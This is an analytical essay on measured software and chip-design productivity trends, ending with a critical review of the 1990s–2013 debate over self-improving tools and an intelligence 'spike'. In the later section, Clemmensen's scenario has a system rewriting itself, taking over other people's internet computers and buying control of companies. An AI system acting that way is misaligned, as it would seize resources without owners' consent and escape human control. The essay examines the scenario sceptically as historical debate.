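The most careful study of productivity over these years is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* (2005), by Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues. It covers 602 projects that 32 companies carried out between 1978 and 2003. The data come from a shared database in Finland, which companies paid a yearly fee to use, with a discount for adding their own projects. Experts checked each entry, and after 1995 they recounted the older projects under the new rules for function points. This kept the unit of measurement from changing partway through, as it does in most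 long series.

Projects from 1978–94 averaged 0.177 function points per hour, or 5.6 hours per function point. Projects from 1997–2003 averaged 0.233 per hour, or 4.3 hours per function point. Productivity therefore rose by about a third, which is 2% or 3% a year depending on the midpoint chosen for each period.

But the two samples contained different kinds of project. The later one included maintenance as well as new development, its projects tended to be smaller, and more of them came from insurance companies, which were among the least productive. To account for these differences, Premraj and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a project's effort from its size, its business sector, and whether it was new development or maintenance. The equation has a separate slope for size in each year, and a lower slope means less effort for a project of a given size. Comparing the slopes shows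 how productivity changed among otherwise similar projects.

The slopes improved until the early 1990s, worsened until about 1997, then improved gently and leveled off. A first version without the terms for sector showed no improvement after 1992, because banking and insurance projects, which lowered the average, were becoming more common. The raw yearly figures alone would have suggested that Finnish programmers had stopped improving.

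The dip in the mid-1990s overlaps with the falls that Rubin and QSM reported, even though the data come from another country and use another unit of size. That makes it less likely that both American records were wrong about the direction. It does little to confirm the size of the falls, because the Finnish database has only three projects for 1995 and the worsening was mild enough that the 1997–2003 average was still well above the earlier one. The US projects in the Q/P Management Group database got much worse over almost the same years as the Finnish recovery. Either the two countries diverged sharply or, more likely, one or both samples reflect who contributed data more than they reflect programmers in general.

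Progress also varied widely between industries. Banks doubled their output per hour, from 0.116 function points to 0.237, and insurers went from 0.116 to 0.191. Manufacturers stayed at about 0.34. The database's operators suggested that banks were benefiting from heavy investment in new system designs during the 1990s. Banks may also have been catching up, since they were still well behind manufacturers even after doubling their output.

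The year a project began accounted for 8% of the variation in productivity, while the company that carried it out accounted for 26%. For a Finnish customer around 2000, choosing the right supplier would have mattered more than waiting for the tools to improve. This agrees with QSM's tenfold spread. The two effects are hard to separate from the type of work, though, because nearly every company in the database worked in a single sector.

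### Smaller projects and borrowed code

QSM again has the longest record for the years after 2000. Its *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024) covers more than 10,000 business projects completed since 1980. The table gives the averages for each decade, with lines per hour calculated from the two rows above it. The productivity index is QSM's rescaled version of process productivity.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
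|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and modified lines | 71,500 | 64,100 | 33,900 | 23,500 |
| Hours of work | 17,328 | 14,079 | 8,454 | 9,213 |
| Lines per hour | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Months to complete | 16.5 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Productivity index | 14.8 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 13.4 |

In these data, Clemmensen's complaint came at the end of the best decade for programmer productivity. QSM suspected that repairs for the Year 2000 bug had inflated the figures for the late 1990s, since they were large jobs with little original design. It describes productivity since 2000 as essentially flat. Measuring output in function points instead of lines of code gives a similar result. The average project delivered 59% fewer function points in the 2010s than in the 1980s and took 47% fewer hours, so output per hour fell by about a quarter.

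Beckett (2013), in *Let's Get Serious About Productivity*, found a steeper decline among more than 2,000 QSM projects sized in function points. The median output per person-month since 2005 was about half that of 1990–94, and he blamed managers. Projects that spent more than a fifth of their effort on analysis and design produced 28% more function points per person-month than the others, yet the share spent on this work had fallen. Tight schedules had a much larger effect. Median output was almost 30 function points per person-month on projects with the most generous schedules and fewer than 5 on those with the most aggressive. Part of this gap may be because the teams under pressure had harder jobs, but it is what one would expect from QSM's formula.

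Projects also became smaller, and small projects carry more overhead for their size. The typical project in Beckett's data shrank from 394 function points in the early 1990s to 144 after 2005. In the Finnish data, effort on maintenance projects rose with size to the power of 0.72, so a project 2.7 times smaller would take roughly a third more effort per function point. That would explain nearly half of the decline Beckett found. For new development, however, Premraj and colleagues found effort almost exactly proportional to size, so smaller projects would explain none of the decline.

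Code reuse distorts the productivity figures more than project size does. QSM counts code that a team writes or modifies, but not code it takes unchanged from open-source libraries, frameworks or older systems. Fewer and fewer of its clients report how much unchanged code they use. Donald Reifer, a consultant who has collected figures from software companies for 30 years, counts each reused line as a fraction of a new one. In Reifer (2017), *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*, a line of new code counts as 1, a line with minor changes as 0.35, a line from a component designed for reuse as 0.15, and a line carried over untouched from an earlier version as 0.02.

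Suppose a team in 1985 writes a program of 50,000 lines in 10,000 hours. In 2015 another team builds an equivalent program by writing 10,000 lines and taking 40,000 from libraries, and needs 2,500 hours, including the time it spends learning to use the libraries. Three ways of counting give three results:

- New lines per hour fall from 5 to 4, a loss of 20%.
- Lines per hour with Reifer's weights rise from 5 to 6.4, a gain of 28%.
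- Delivered lines per hour rise from 5 to 20.

Someone who counted only new code would report a decline, even though the customer gets the same program for a quarter of the work. Delivered lines are also an imperfect measure, since a team can include a huge library and use only one of its functions. Reifer's weights are meant to reflect the work that reuse takes, so, like a count of new code, they leave out most of the benefit.

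With these weights, Reifer found that productivity rose between 2000 and 2010 by 31.8% on commercial projects and 17.1% on military ones, or 2.8% and 1.6% a year. The data came from 1,000 projects at 93 American organizations. He thought gains would have been larger if requirements had not become tougher and products bigger. Bigger products are compatible with QSM's shrinking projects, because a product can keep growing while its makers release it in smaller pieces. Outsiders cannot check Reifer's data, which he keeps private by agreement with the companies. Few projects appear in both his 2000 and 2010 databases, and he had to adjust some of the older figures to make them comparable. The direction of his result is still easier to accept than that of QSM's, because his counting allows for at least some of the reuse that everyone agrees took place.

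### Which kind of "low"

Slow growth has the most support. Finland and Reifer's companies improved by 2% or 3% a year, QSM's clients improved until the 1990s and then slipped, and the Q/P projects got much worse. A tenfold gain in a decade requires 26% a year, and none of these direct counts of output per hour comes close. Only the BEA's preliminary price indexes for 2006–13 are consistent with growth that fast, and only at the top of their range. The direct counts also show no surge before 2022. Growth after that is a new question because of AI tools.

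Productivity in writing new code and new functions grew slowly. It probably grew faster for finished programs, because programmers now use so much ready-made code, but nobody has a long data series for this, so an exact rate would be a guess.

Software productivity has clearly grown more slowly than hardware performance, but the comparison means little, because even growth of 15% a year, several times the rate in Finland and at Reifer's companies, would fall far behind Moore's law.

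Clemmensen seems to have had in mind the level of productivity rather than its trend. A trend can't show whether the level is low, because productivity that stays flat could be far below the limit or close to it. Differences between organizations are more informative. QSM's tenfold spread and the large company effect in Finland both suggest that the average team could have done much better with existing tools and methods, although nobody has shown how much of the difference would remain if every team had the same job. This supports Clemmensen's complaint about low productivity more than his hope for a breakthrough, because a weak organization can catch up by copying a strong one only once, and the strong one still needs a new tool to improve further.

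## What the chip design measurements showed, from 1990 to 2022

Clemmensen's complaint covered hardware as well as software, and in 1997 the chip industry was making a similar complaint about itself. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), a chapter in a National Research Council volume, described what the industry called the "design productivity crisis." William Spencer, of the chipmakers' research consortium SEMATECH, wrote that the complexity of chips was growing by roughly 60% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. He credited the figures to a March 1996 review and presented them as the consensus of experts in industry, government and universities. The design productivity gap is the widening difference between the number of transistors a chip can hold and the number its designers can use.

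People often quote more exact rates for the gap, with transistors on a leading-edge chip growing 58% a year and the productivity of processor designers growing 21%. Both rates appear in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), which listed the technology the industry would need up to 2012. At those rates, the number of designers a leading-edge chip needs would rise by about 30% a year (1.58 / 1.21 ≈ 1.31), and a team of 100 would pass 250 in three and a half years. Members of the roadmap's design group agreed that "a crisis is approaching" and thought that teams of more than 250 to 300 were becoming inefficient, much as Brooks had found with software.

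Later accounts used different rates. Harry Foster, a verification specialist at the design-software company Mentor Graphics, looked back on the warning in a conference talk. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gave SEMATECH's figures as 40% and 20%. In an earlier set of slides, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, he had assumed 58% and 41% and called this an optimistic view. The last column of the table shows how far chips would outgrow designers' productivity in ten years at each pair of rates.

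| Rates from | Growth of chips per year | Growth of designers' productivity per year | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| 1997 roadmap | 58% | 21% | 14-fold |
| Foster's talk | 40% | 20% | 4.7-fold |
| Foster's slides | 58% | 41% | 3-fold |

An industry with a threefold shortage of designers might get by with some hiring and more reuse of old designs, but one with an 18-fold shortage has to change how it works.

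The highest growth rates probably describe memory chips. In a table in Spencer's chapter, the number of bits on a memory chip rises from 64 million in 1995 to 64 billion in 2010, or 58% a year. But a memory chip repeats one small cell, so most of those transistors need hardly any design. In the same table, the number of logic transistors per square centimeter of a microprocessor rises by only 23% a year. Chips were also getting larger, and elsewhere in the chapter Spencer expected the number of transistors on a single chip to rise from 10 million in 1995 to nearly 50 million six years later, or 31% a year. With design productivity growing at 20% a year, the number of transistors per chip would outgrow productivity by a factor of 2.4 in ten years.

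The figure for designers was uncertain too. In March 1998, four months before Clemmensen's message, Richard Howard of Lucent Technologies discussed the new roadmap in a trade magazine. Howard (1998), in *Design and test*, admitted that measures of design productivity were "still rudimentary", partly because companies did not like to reveal what their designs cost or how long they took. Spencer ended by predicting that all his earlier predictions were wrong, since engineers had usually found ways past such barriers.

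### The gain from reuse

By 2001 the roadmap had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). An appendix to its chapter *Design* (2001) contains a detailed estimate of designers' productivity. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest started from 1990, when engineers began to describe circuits in code and let software turn the code into gates, and attributed a productivity gain to each later innovation.

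| Year | Innovation | Gain | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run the layout software themselves | 38.9% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who follow a design from code to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks, up to 75,000 gates | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks, up to 1 million gates | 38.9% | 56,000 |
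| 2001 | One integrated set of tools from code to layout | 63.6% | 91,000 |

Chip design productivity rose 23-fold in 11 years, or about 33% a year. Up to 1995 it rose by 18% a year, close to the rates that had caused alarm. Then reusing small blocks made designers 4.4 times as productive. Without that step, the total gain would have been about fivefold, or 16% a year. If Dataquest was right, block reuse was a breakthrough in hardware development, and it came the year before Clemmensen wrote that one was "not unreasonable."

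The step may have been smaller or more gradual than these figures suggest. Dataquest measured the starting level but "calibrated" the gains, and 38.9% and 63.6% each appear twice in the table, which would be unlikely if someone had measured each innovation separately. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) also describes the roadmap's gains as "forecast or calibrated." The design group of the 1997 roadmap, writing in the year of the supposed step, saw little substantial progress since 1994.

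Amdahl's law provides another check, since reuse can make a job 4.4 times as fast only if it removes at least 77% of the work. The 1997 roadmap put reuse at 40% that year for chips that hold a whole system, and projected that it would not reach 80% until 2009. Even if the reused blocks take no effort, 40% reuse makes the job only 1.67 times as fast. Dataquest may have been describing what the best teams could do with the new method, while most teams took years to adopt it. With 1.67 in place of 4.4, productivity rises a little under ninefold from 1990 to 2001. That is 22% a year, or sevenfold every ten years, so designers' productivity was not stagnant on either estimate.

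The appendix also puts the gains in dollars, using the example of a handheld organizer chip with 3 million logic gates. At 91,000 gates per designer-year, the chip takes 33 designer-years. Each designer-year costs about $460,000 in pay, overheads and software, so the design costs about $15 million. At 1990 productivity, it would take 750 designer-years and cost $342 million. That is 23 times as much, which matches the productivity gain because the calculation just converts the productivity estimate into dollars. The $327 million difference is not money anyone saved, because no company would have paid $342 million to design an organizer chip. Without the new methods, a company would have made a simpler one. Luu made the same point about software.

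A Japanese working group estimated that a designer in 1999 produced 360,000 gates of new logic a year, or 720,000 gates when using existing blocks. The first figure is six times Dataquest's, a bigger difference than the entire gain that Dataquest credited to small blocks. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), another chapter of the roadmap, equates it with 1,000 gates a day, which assumes 360 working days a year. The Japanese figures also imply that reuse can at most double productivity. Estimates of the growth rate are a little more reliable than estimates of the level, because a group that counts generously in one year will probably do so in the next.

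Even 22% a year is far more than the 2% or 3% that the Finnish software data showed. Some of the difference comes from different ways of counting reused work. The appendix divides all the logic gates on a chip, including those in reused blocks, by the effort of designing it. QSM's software records leave out code reused unchanged, so they miss most of the gain from reuse.

### Where the gain went

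A 4.4-fold gain equals about four years of Moore's law when the number of transistors doubles every two years. Chips did start to improve faster in the late 1990s, but there was no jump of that size, as there should have been if better design had passed straight into better chips. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, dates a marked acceleration in semiconductor technology to the mid-1990s. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) reports that the roadmap committee cut the expected doubling time from three years to two because of technological ability and competition. In the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Spencer says that the industry reached 1-gigabit memory by speeding up the generations of technology rather than skipping one. Design methods may have contributed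 to the acceleration, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because these accounts are mostly about manufacturing and the acceleration began before the date Dataquest gave for the reuse of small blocks.

Most of the gain in design productivity went into filling larger chips. At 40% a year, the lower of the growth rates quoted, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen 40-fold between 1990 and 2001. Designers became at most 23 times as productive over that period, so even the whole gain was not enough to fill the larger chips. Moss had raised the same possibility for software.

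The industry planned to go on using productivity this way. The 2001 roadmap set targets for productivity on system chips to rise nearly a hundredfold, from 1.2 million logic transistors per designer-year in 2001 to 117 million in 2016, and for the time to design a new chip to fall from 12 months to 9. Almost all of the gain would go into bigger designs. Customers would get each chip only three months sooner, which would hardly help anyone who needed it to design the next generation.

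Designers could also fill a chip with memory, which takes little design work. *System Drivers* projected that if chip size stayed fixed, the design budget stayed at ten person-years, and productivity grew by 42% per generation of technology, about 95% of the chip would have to be memory by 2016. To keep the freedom that designers had in 2001, productivity would have to double with each three-year generation on the roadmap, or grow by 26% a year. Dataquest's figure of 33% a year exceeds that, but it falls to 16% without small-block reuse. Keeping up therefore depended on finding more gains like those from reuse.

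Microprocessor designers could also use the space by putting several copies of the same processor core on one chip. The roadmap projected that the number of cores would double with each generation, partly because this let teams reuse existing logic and verification work. Copying a core doubles the gates per designer-year with very little work, but whether it makes the computer twice as useful depends on the programs it runs.

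Software also limited the benefit. According to the 2001 roadmap, it routinely accounted for 80% of the cost of developing an embedded system, such as the electronics in a phone or a car. Even free chip design would therefore have cut that cost by at most 20%. The roadmap also cites a rule of thumb from consumer electronics that a product's usefulness grows only linearly while its transistor count grows exponentially. The rule is too loose to calculate with, but it suggests that capability rose more slowly than gates per designer-year.

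### Why Foster said the gap never happened

Foster said in his 2013 talk that the industry had never felt the effects of the gap, and the headcounts support him. The 1997 roadmap's rates imply that a leading-edge chip would need about 55 times as many designers after 15 years. In surveys that the Wilson Research Group carried out for Foster's employer, the average number of designers on a project grew by 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, or by about half in total, according to *Part 8* of Siemens' series on the 2022 survey. The average project is less ambitious than a leading-edge one, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

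In *Trends in Functional Verification*, Foster (2017) credited automation and reuse with closing the gap. Besides reusing their own blocks, companies could increasingly buy them from outside suppliers. Siemens (2013) attributed the increase in reuse to demand for embedded processor cores and standard interfaces, which connect a chip to memory or other devices.

Buying blocks from suppliers spread the extra work of making a design reusable across many customers, which solved a problem that had held back reuse in software. The 2001 roadmap estimated that designing a block for others to reuse takes two to five times as much work as designing it for one chip. A company that builds such a block for itself starts to save effort between the third and sixth use, and may never reuse it that often. A supplier with 50 customers easily passes that point. Interfaces and processor cores also suit reuse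 because published standards describe what they must do and many different chips need them. Mathematical routines had suited software reuse for similar reasons. As standards become more complicated, fewer companies find it worthwhile to build their own version.

In *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, Semiconductor Engineering's article on the 2020 survey, Joe Mallett of Synopsys said that a chip might have had 20 blocks ten years earlier, with half of them reused, and now had 60, with 70% reused. On those figures, the number of new blocks rose from 10 to 18 while the total tripled. Stephane Leclerc of Cadence said that stricter design rules had raised productivity by 30% to 40% and increased the chip's area by less than 1%. The article reported that team sizes had stayed flat since 2016 although designs had grown, but Jeremiah Cessna of Cadence said that teams for the most advanced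 chips were still growing. Nearly everyone quoted, including these three, works for a company that sells design tools or blocks, so they have an interest in praising reuse.

Reuse also seems to have raised productivity more than some of the tools the industry was counting on. Dataquest had forecast a 60% gain in 2005 from describing hardware and software together at a higher level than existing design code. Tech Design Forums says that Cadence's VCC, a pioneering tool of this type, "came and went", but that reuse raised productivity enough to keep design costs from becoming prohibitive.

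Foster sometimes overstated his case. In a 2017 slide, he claimed that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, but his chart compares the number of electronic engineers with the number of transistors that factories produced. If a factory makes a billion copies of a chip instead of a million, this measure rises a thousandfold even if designers do no extra work. Not everyone in the industry thought the problem had gone away, either. The 2009 edition of the ITRS roadmap still warned that the gap put investment in chips at risk, and that companies spent far more on manufacturing technology than on design technology.

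### The shortage moves to verification

In the talk, Foster also warned of a worse gap in verification. The 1997 roadmap estimated that verification already took between a third and a half of design time, and by 2001 microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. Buying tested blocks saves some of this work, but the team still has to check that the blocks work together correctly. For example, a signal that crosses between clock domains, which are regions that each run on their own clock, can arrive at the wrong moment even if both regions work correctly alone. In the 2016 Wilson survey, chips with fewer than 5 million gates had about 5 clock domains, and chips with more than 80 million gates had about 16.

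The surveys do not show verification effort growing at the "double exponential rate" that Foster described. The number of states a circuit can be in does grow that fast, because each extra bit of storage doubles it and the number of bits grows exponentially, but engineers never test every state. Siemens' *Part 8* of the series on the 2016 survey found that the average number of verification engineers on a project rose by 10.4% a year from 2007 to 2016, against 3.6% for designers. The 2022 survey put the growth from 2007 to 2022 at 6.2% a year. Compounding these rates gives a 2.4-fold increase by 2016 and a 2.5-fold increase by 2022, so nearly all of the growth came before 2016, whereas double exponential growth would have become faster every year. The share of project time that teams spent on verification was also steady, at 56% in 2012 and 53% in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's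 *The Weather Report*.

Verification still takes a large share of the work. By 2022 the average project had about as many verification engineers as designers, and processor projects could have five times as many. Designers themselves spent 49% of their time on verification. If a project has 12 of each, roughly the average that SemiWiki gives for peak staffing, then the equivalent of 18 of the 24 engineers are verifying and 6 are designing. By Amdahl's law, a tool that did all the remaining design work instantly would let this team finish 1.34 times as fast, while one that halved the verification work would let it finish 1.6 times as fast. These figures are rough because the two groups may reach their peak numbers at different times, but they show how much the main target for a new tool had shifted from design to verification since 1990.

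The surveys also record whether the checking succeeded. A project has first-silicon success if the first version to come back from the factory is good enough to go into production. About 30% of projects achieved this for about 20 years. Siemens reported 32% in the 2020 survey, but its *Part 12*, on the 2022 results, gave 24%, the lowest figure in the series up to then (it fell again to 14% in 2024). About two-thirds of projects finished late, a share that had hardly changed since 2012.

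Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if customers think that verification is going badly. It also wrote the questions and analyzed the answers. But the Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2022) says that the survey left out the company's own customer list to avoid bias. The survey had 980 participants and a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. Only some participants worked on this kind of chip, so the margin of error for the success rate is wider, but a fall of eight points in two years is probably not due to chance alone.

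The cause is less certain. Teams had almost stopped adding verification engineers while their designs kept growing, so they may have been letting more mistakes through. More chips also included analog circuits, which are hard to tune, but analog failures had already jumped in the 2020 survey, when the success rate was still normal. Participants most often blamed logic errors in the design, and many complained of specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing. Getting the specification right is essential work in Brooks's sense. After a failure, the team has to wait for another run through the factory, and producing more gates per designer each year doesn't shorten that wait.

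## Would better tools feed on themselves? The dispute from 1996 to 2013

Reuse made chip designers several times as productive, but most of the gain went into filling larger chips. In his 1996 essay *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen expected far more from better tools because engineers could use them to make still better tools. He argued that this feedback had been speeding up progress since the Renaissance, with extra jumps after inventions such as the printing press and the computer. He thought the next jump would set off others in quick succession, until nothing was left to discover.

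### From software to factories

The scenario starts with a programmer and a set of development tools. Clemmensen defined intelligence as "technical creativity," and the programmer and computer together need only be slightly better at it than the most intelligent human. The programmer sets goals, recognizes patterns and makes decisions. The computer stores information, calculates and shows the results as a moving picture, like a flight simulator. Clemmensen thought a joystick and a microphone would be fast enough for the programmer's replies. He preferred this partnership to a purely artificial intelligence because it required no breakthrough in understanding how people think, and engineers could build it in small steps, each useful in itself.

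| Step | Clemmensen's estimate of the time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The partnership becomes better than any human at invention | None given | New software |
| It rewrites its software and makes full use of the computers on the internet | A few hours at most | Access to other people's computers |
| It buys control of companies and orders machine tools and more computers | Days to three weeks at human speed, perhaps only hours | Money, factories and deliveries |
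| It builds assemblers, molecular machines that can build more of themselves | Impossible to predict | A technology nobody had |

Only the first two steps can happen without factories. In May 1998, Clemmensen compared the computing power on the internet to a supercooled liquid, which freezes suddenly when someone drops in a seed crystal. The crystal was software that nobody had written yet. If he was right, the world already had enough hardware and lacked only the software, which is why programmers' low productivity mattered so much to him.

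The human partner would slow the second step. If the programmer's decisions take up a tenth of the time needed to improve the software, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast computer would speed up the work only tenfold. Clemmensen allowed that the partnership might eventually no longer need a human. But he had included one because computers could not yet recognize patterns or make decisions well enough. To do without the human within hours, the partnership would first have to solve this problem in artificial intelligence, which he had hoped to avoid.

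By Clemmensen's own account, the second step also ends, once the software makes the best possible use of every computer available. The gain might be huge, but it would happen only once unless the third step followed, and three weeks is too short for much of that step. A factory needs weeks or months to make a chip, so chips with a new processor design could not arrive in time. The partnership could buy computers already in stock, but those would be no better than anyone else's.

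Clemmensen's millionfold estimate for 20 years of Moore's law was too high by his own figures, since in 1996 he had put the doubling time at 18 months. Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) used the same doubling time and correctly put a millionfold gain about 30 years away. The mistake makes little difference to the scenario, though, because Clemmensen thought the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough.

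### Replies on the mailing list

Moss objected that computers already helped to design computers, so the existing trend included their contribution. This is a good reason not to count that contribution twice, but progress could still accelerate. By Amdahl's law, automating the first half of a job only doubles its speed, while automating most of what remains can multiply it many times. A trend can therefore look steady at first and then speed up sharply as computers take over the rest of the work. In chip design before 2001, however, the growing difficulty of designs offset most of the extra help from computers, much as Moss would have expected.

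Eugene Leitl, who replied to Clemmensen the next morning, wanted to remove the "human programmer bottleneck". He hoped to do this with evolvable hardware, which uses chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. A program tries many random circuits, scores each one on the task, keeps the best and varies them to make the next batch. A person only has to decide how to score the circuits, and Leitl thought these instructions could be as informal as asking for a filet mignon.

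But a computer can't score thousands of circuits against an informal wish. Somebody has to turn the wish into a test, which is the specification work Brooks considered the hardest part of programming. Leitl also admitted that the evolved circuits would be opaque, which would make them hard to verify. Moss, in his reply to Clemmensen, wrote that such methods had not had much success on large projects. Two years later, Lanier, who enjoyed doing this kind of research, thought that more than a decade of work worldwide had produced nothing that would improve software in general.

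In May 1998, Anders Sandberg objected to the idea that one group could leave everyone else behind, telling Clemmensen that no single breakthrough had ever let a group do so. Clemmensen summed up their positions as the "spike" and the "swell." In the spike, one or a few people start a transition that takes days or weeks. In the swell, a large part of the research community brings it about over perhaps a decade.

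Clemmensen thought their real disagreement was about whether one improvement in intelligence makes the next one easy to find. Suppose display specialists invent a screen that helps people think. In the swell, they publish it, and a computer networking laboratory uses it to progress somewhat faster on its own hard problems. In the spike, the inventors become clever enough to solve the networking problems themselves and go straight on to the next field.

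He conceded that the historical evidence supported the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more capable, and none had caused a spike. He answered that history cannot be a guide because a spike can happen only once. This is true of the spike itself, but two years earlier he had relied on history to predict one of its causes, telling Hanson that he expected a long series of "big wins" in computing because of the trend of the previous 30 years. If the past is good evidence that improvements will keep coming, it is also some evidence of how quickly one improvement leads to another.

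### Hanson's argument about hiring

Robin Hanson, later an economics professor at George Mason University, answered Clemmensen in September 1996. He agreed that computing capacity would probably keep doubling every 18 months, but doubted that this rate depended much on how clever the researchers were. He argued that companies would hire a lot more researchers if that made a big difference, and would pay a higher premium for intelligence if it mattered that much. In his view, good ideas were plentiful and the main expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out.

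The hiring argument is weaker than it looks because a company weighs the cost of a researcher against its own profit, which is only part of the value of the research. Suppose an extra researcher costs $150,000 a year and produces advances worth $1 million to everyone who uses computers. A company that captures a tenth of this value would earn $100,000 and lose $50,000 by hiring. If companies that capture a tenth decline to hire at $150,000, this shows only that an extra researcher is worth less than $1.5 million a year to the world. If they capture a hundredth, the limit rises to $15 million. A chipmaker with patents and trade secrets probably captures more than a university does, so the argument is stronger for Intel than for basic science.

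Companies may also have wanted more people than they could hire. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee complained of a labor shortage in 1999, and the 1997 chip roadmap raised concerns about design teams that were already too large to work well. As Brooks's law implies, adding many engineers is a poor substitute for making the existing ones faster. Low returns from adding people therefore don't show that better tools would also have low returns.

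Hanson's point about intelligence is closer to Clemmensen's scenario, which involves one very capable inventor rather than a crowd. But wages can only reflect differences among people companies can hire, and only as far as managers can recognize ability in advance. They don't show what something more inventive than any human would be worth.

These objections don't refute the claim about grunge work, but whether it supports Clemmensen depends on what the work is. Hanson's point supports Clemmensen when an engineer tries out an idea by writing and debugging a program, because better development tools speed up that work. It counts against Clemmensen if the engineer is waiting for a factory to make a test chip. If such waiting takes 80% of a project, eliminating all the thinking and programming makes the project only 1.25 times as fast.

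In September 1998, Hanson added two arguments. The first, which John Clark quoted in a reply, was that if a few big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and a newcomer who had mastered it could program AI almost as well as the experts. Hanson argued that newcomers could do nothing of the kind, so progress must depend on many small insights that take years to pick up. Clark accepted the point but asked what would happen if the rate of discovering small insights rose enormously. The argument is limited in this respect, because a machine that can test ideas day and night may be well suited to finding many small insights, even if a lone genius is not.

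Hanson's second argument, in a message to Hal Finney, was that people had always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Hanson thought the pace at which society absorbs changes had long limited growth. That limit matters less for tools that improve tools, since only the group that makes them has to adopt them. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make growth faster, but he rejected the idea of a sudden "flash" of acceleration.

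### Lanier and Kurzweil on software

Lanier attacked the assumption that software would keep up with hardware. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers could not write much better software as computers got much faster. He blamed several things, including brittleness, his term for the way one small error can stop a whole program. Large programs also accumulate old code, and programmers spend much of their time making incompatible pieces work together.

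Lanier's best-known example is a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. It took an hour around 1990, but ten years later it had to run overnight on a far faster laptop. A computer whose speed doubles every 18 months becomes about 100 times as fast in ten years. If the processor were the only limit, a program that ran for eight hours instead of one would therefore be doing about 800 times as much work. Lanier himself explained that disks had grown faster than the connections to them. His example shows how one slow part can hold up a computer, but it is very weak evidence about how much programmers produce in an hour.

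Lanier's comment on self-improvement bears more directly on Clemmensen. Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined that a program running on top of an ordinary operating system might become clever enough to rewrite the system beneath it. Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change quickly can't change much. A programmer can write a new web applet quickly, but it will look like other applets. Clemmensen's few hours of rewriting would require software that changes both quickly and deeply.

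Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, defended the claim that software was progressing with figures from his own experience. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought a much more accurate one with 100,000 words. He also reported that three or four people at his companies could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years.

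Kurzweil's two claims about productivity are roughly consistent. If "a few months" means three, his modern teams needed about 10 person-months and the old ones at least 144, an improvement of about 14-fold. Doubling every six years, or growing about 12% a year, gives 18-fold over 25 years. That rate is far higher than the 2% or 3% in the Finnish data. Much of the difference could come from reuse, since Kurzweil credited libraries of ready-made code and compared finished products, while the Finnish figures come from function points and recorded hours. But his evidence is one entrepreneur's memory of his own teams, so as a measurement it deserves less weight than the Finnish data.

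Even Kurzweil's rate of productivity growth did not amount to a breakthrough. Productivity that doubles every six years rises 3.2-fold in a decade, well short of the tenfold gain that Brooks had ruled out for any single invention. Kurzweil thought that the price-performance of processors was doubling every year, which would produce Clemmensen's millionfold gain in 20 years. He expected software to catch up because researchers would learn how to program intelligence by studying the human brain, not because programmers would work faster. He thought researchers would have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years.

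Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients. These examples show that engineers can make complex software reliable, but not that they can do it with little effort. The effort matters because a self-improving system would need many reliable changes.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In November 2008, Hanson illustrated the dispute on the blog Overcoming Bias with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company keeps nearly all its improvements private, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and repeats the process until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the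 posts and the replies.

Such loops are common. For example, a machine tool can make parts for a better machine tool. Hanson thought favorable runs of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why a self-improving program should do better than a company with good tools.

Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer systems. In 1968, Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute showed about 1,000 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. According to *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team's members radically more productive,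 even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson already had this team in mind when he told Clemmensen that self-improving groups had done poorly. In *Self-Augmetatation Teams* (1996), he explained that the team's focus on its own work had made it hard for the members to produce tools that other people could use. UberTool's secrecy has a related drawback, since a company that hides its tools loses the suggestions and corrections that outside users would provide.

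One failed team is still weak evidence. Hanson gave no measurement of its productivity, and it worked with the computers of the 1960s, which could do little of the work of writing their own software. Its members also never learned what another 20 years of funding would have achieved. The case counts against Clemmensen mainly because he had named similar organizations, such as companies that design new computers on their own machines, as primitive forerunners of his scenario. He thought they had not integrated their people and tools tightly enough, and Engelbart's team had tried to achieve that tighter integration.

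### Yudkowsky's answer: gains that can be reinvested

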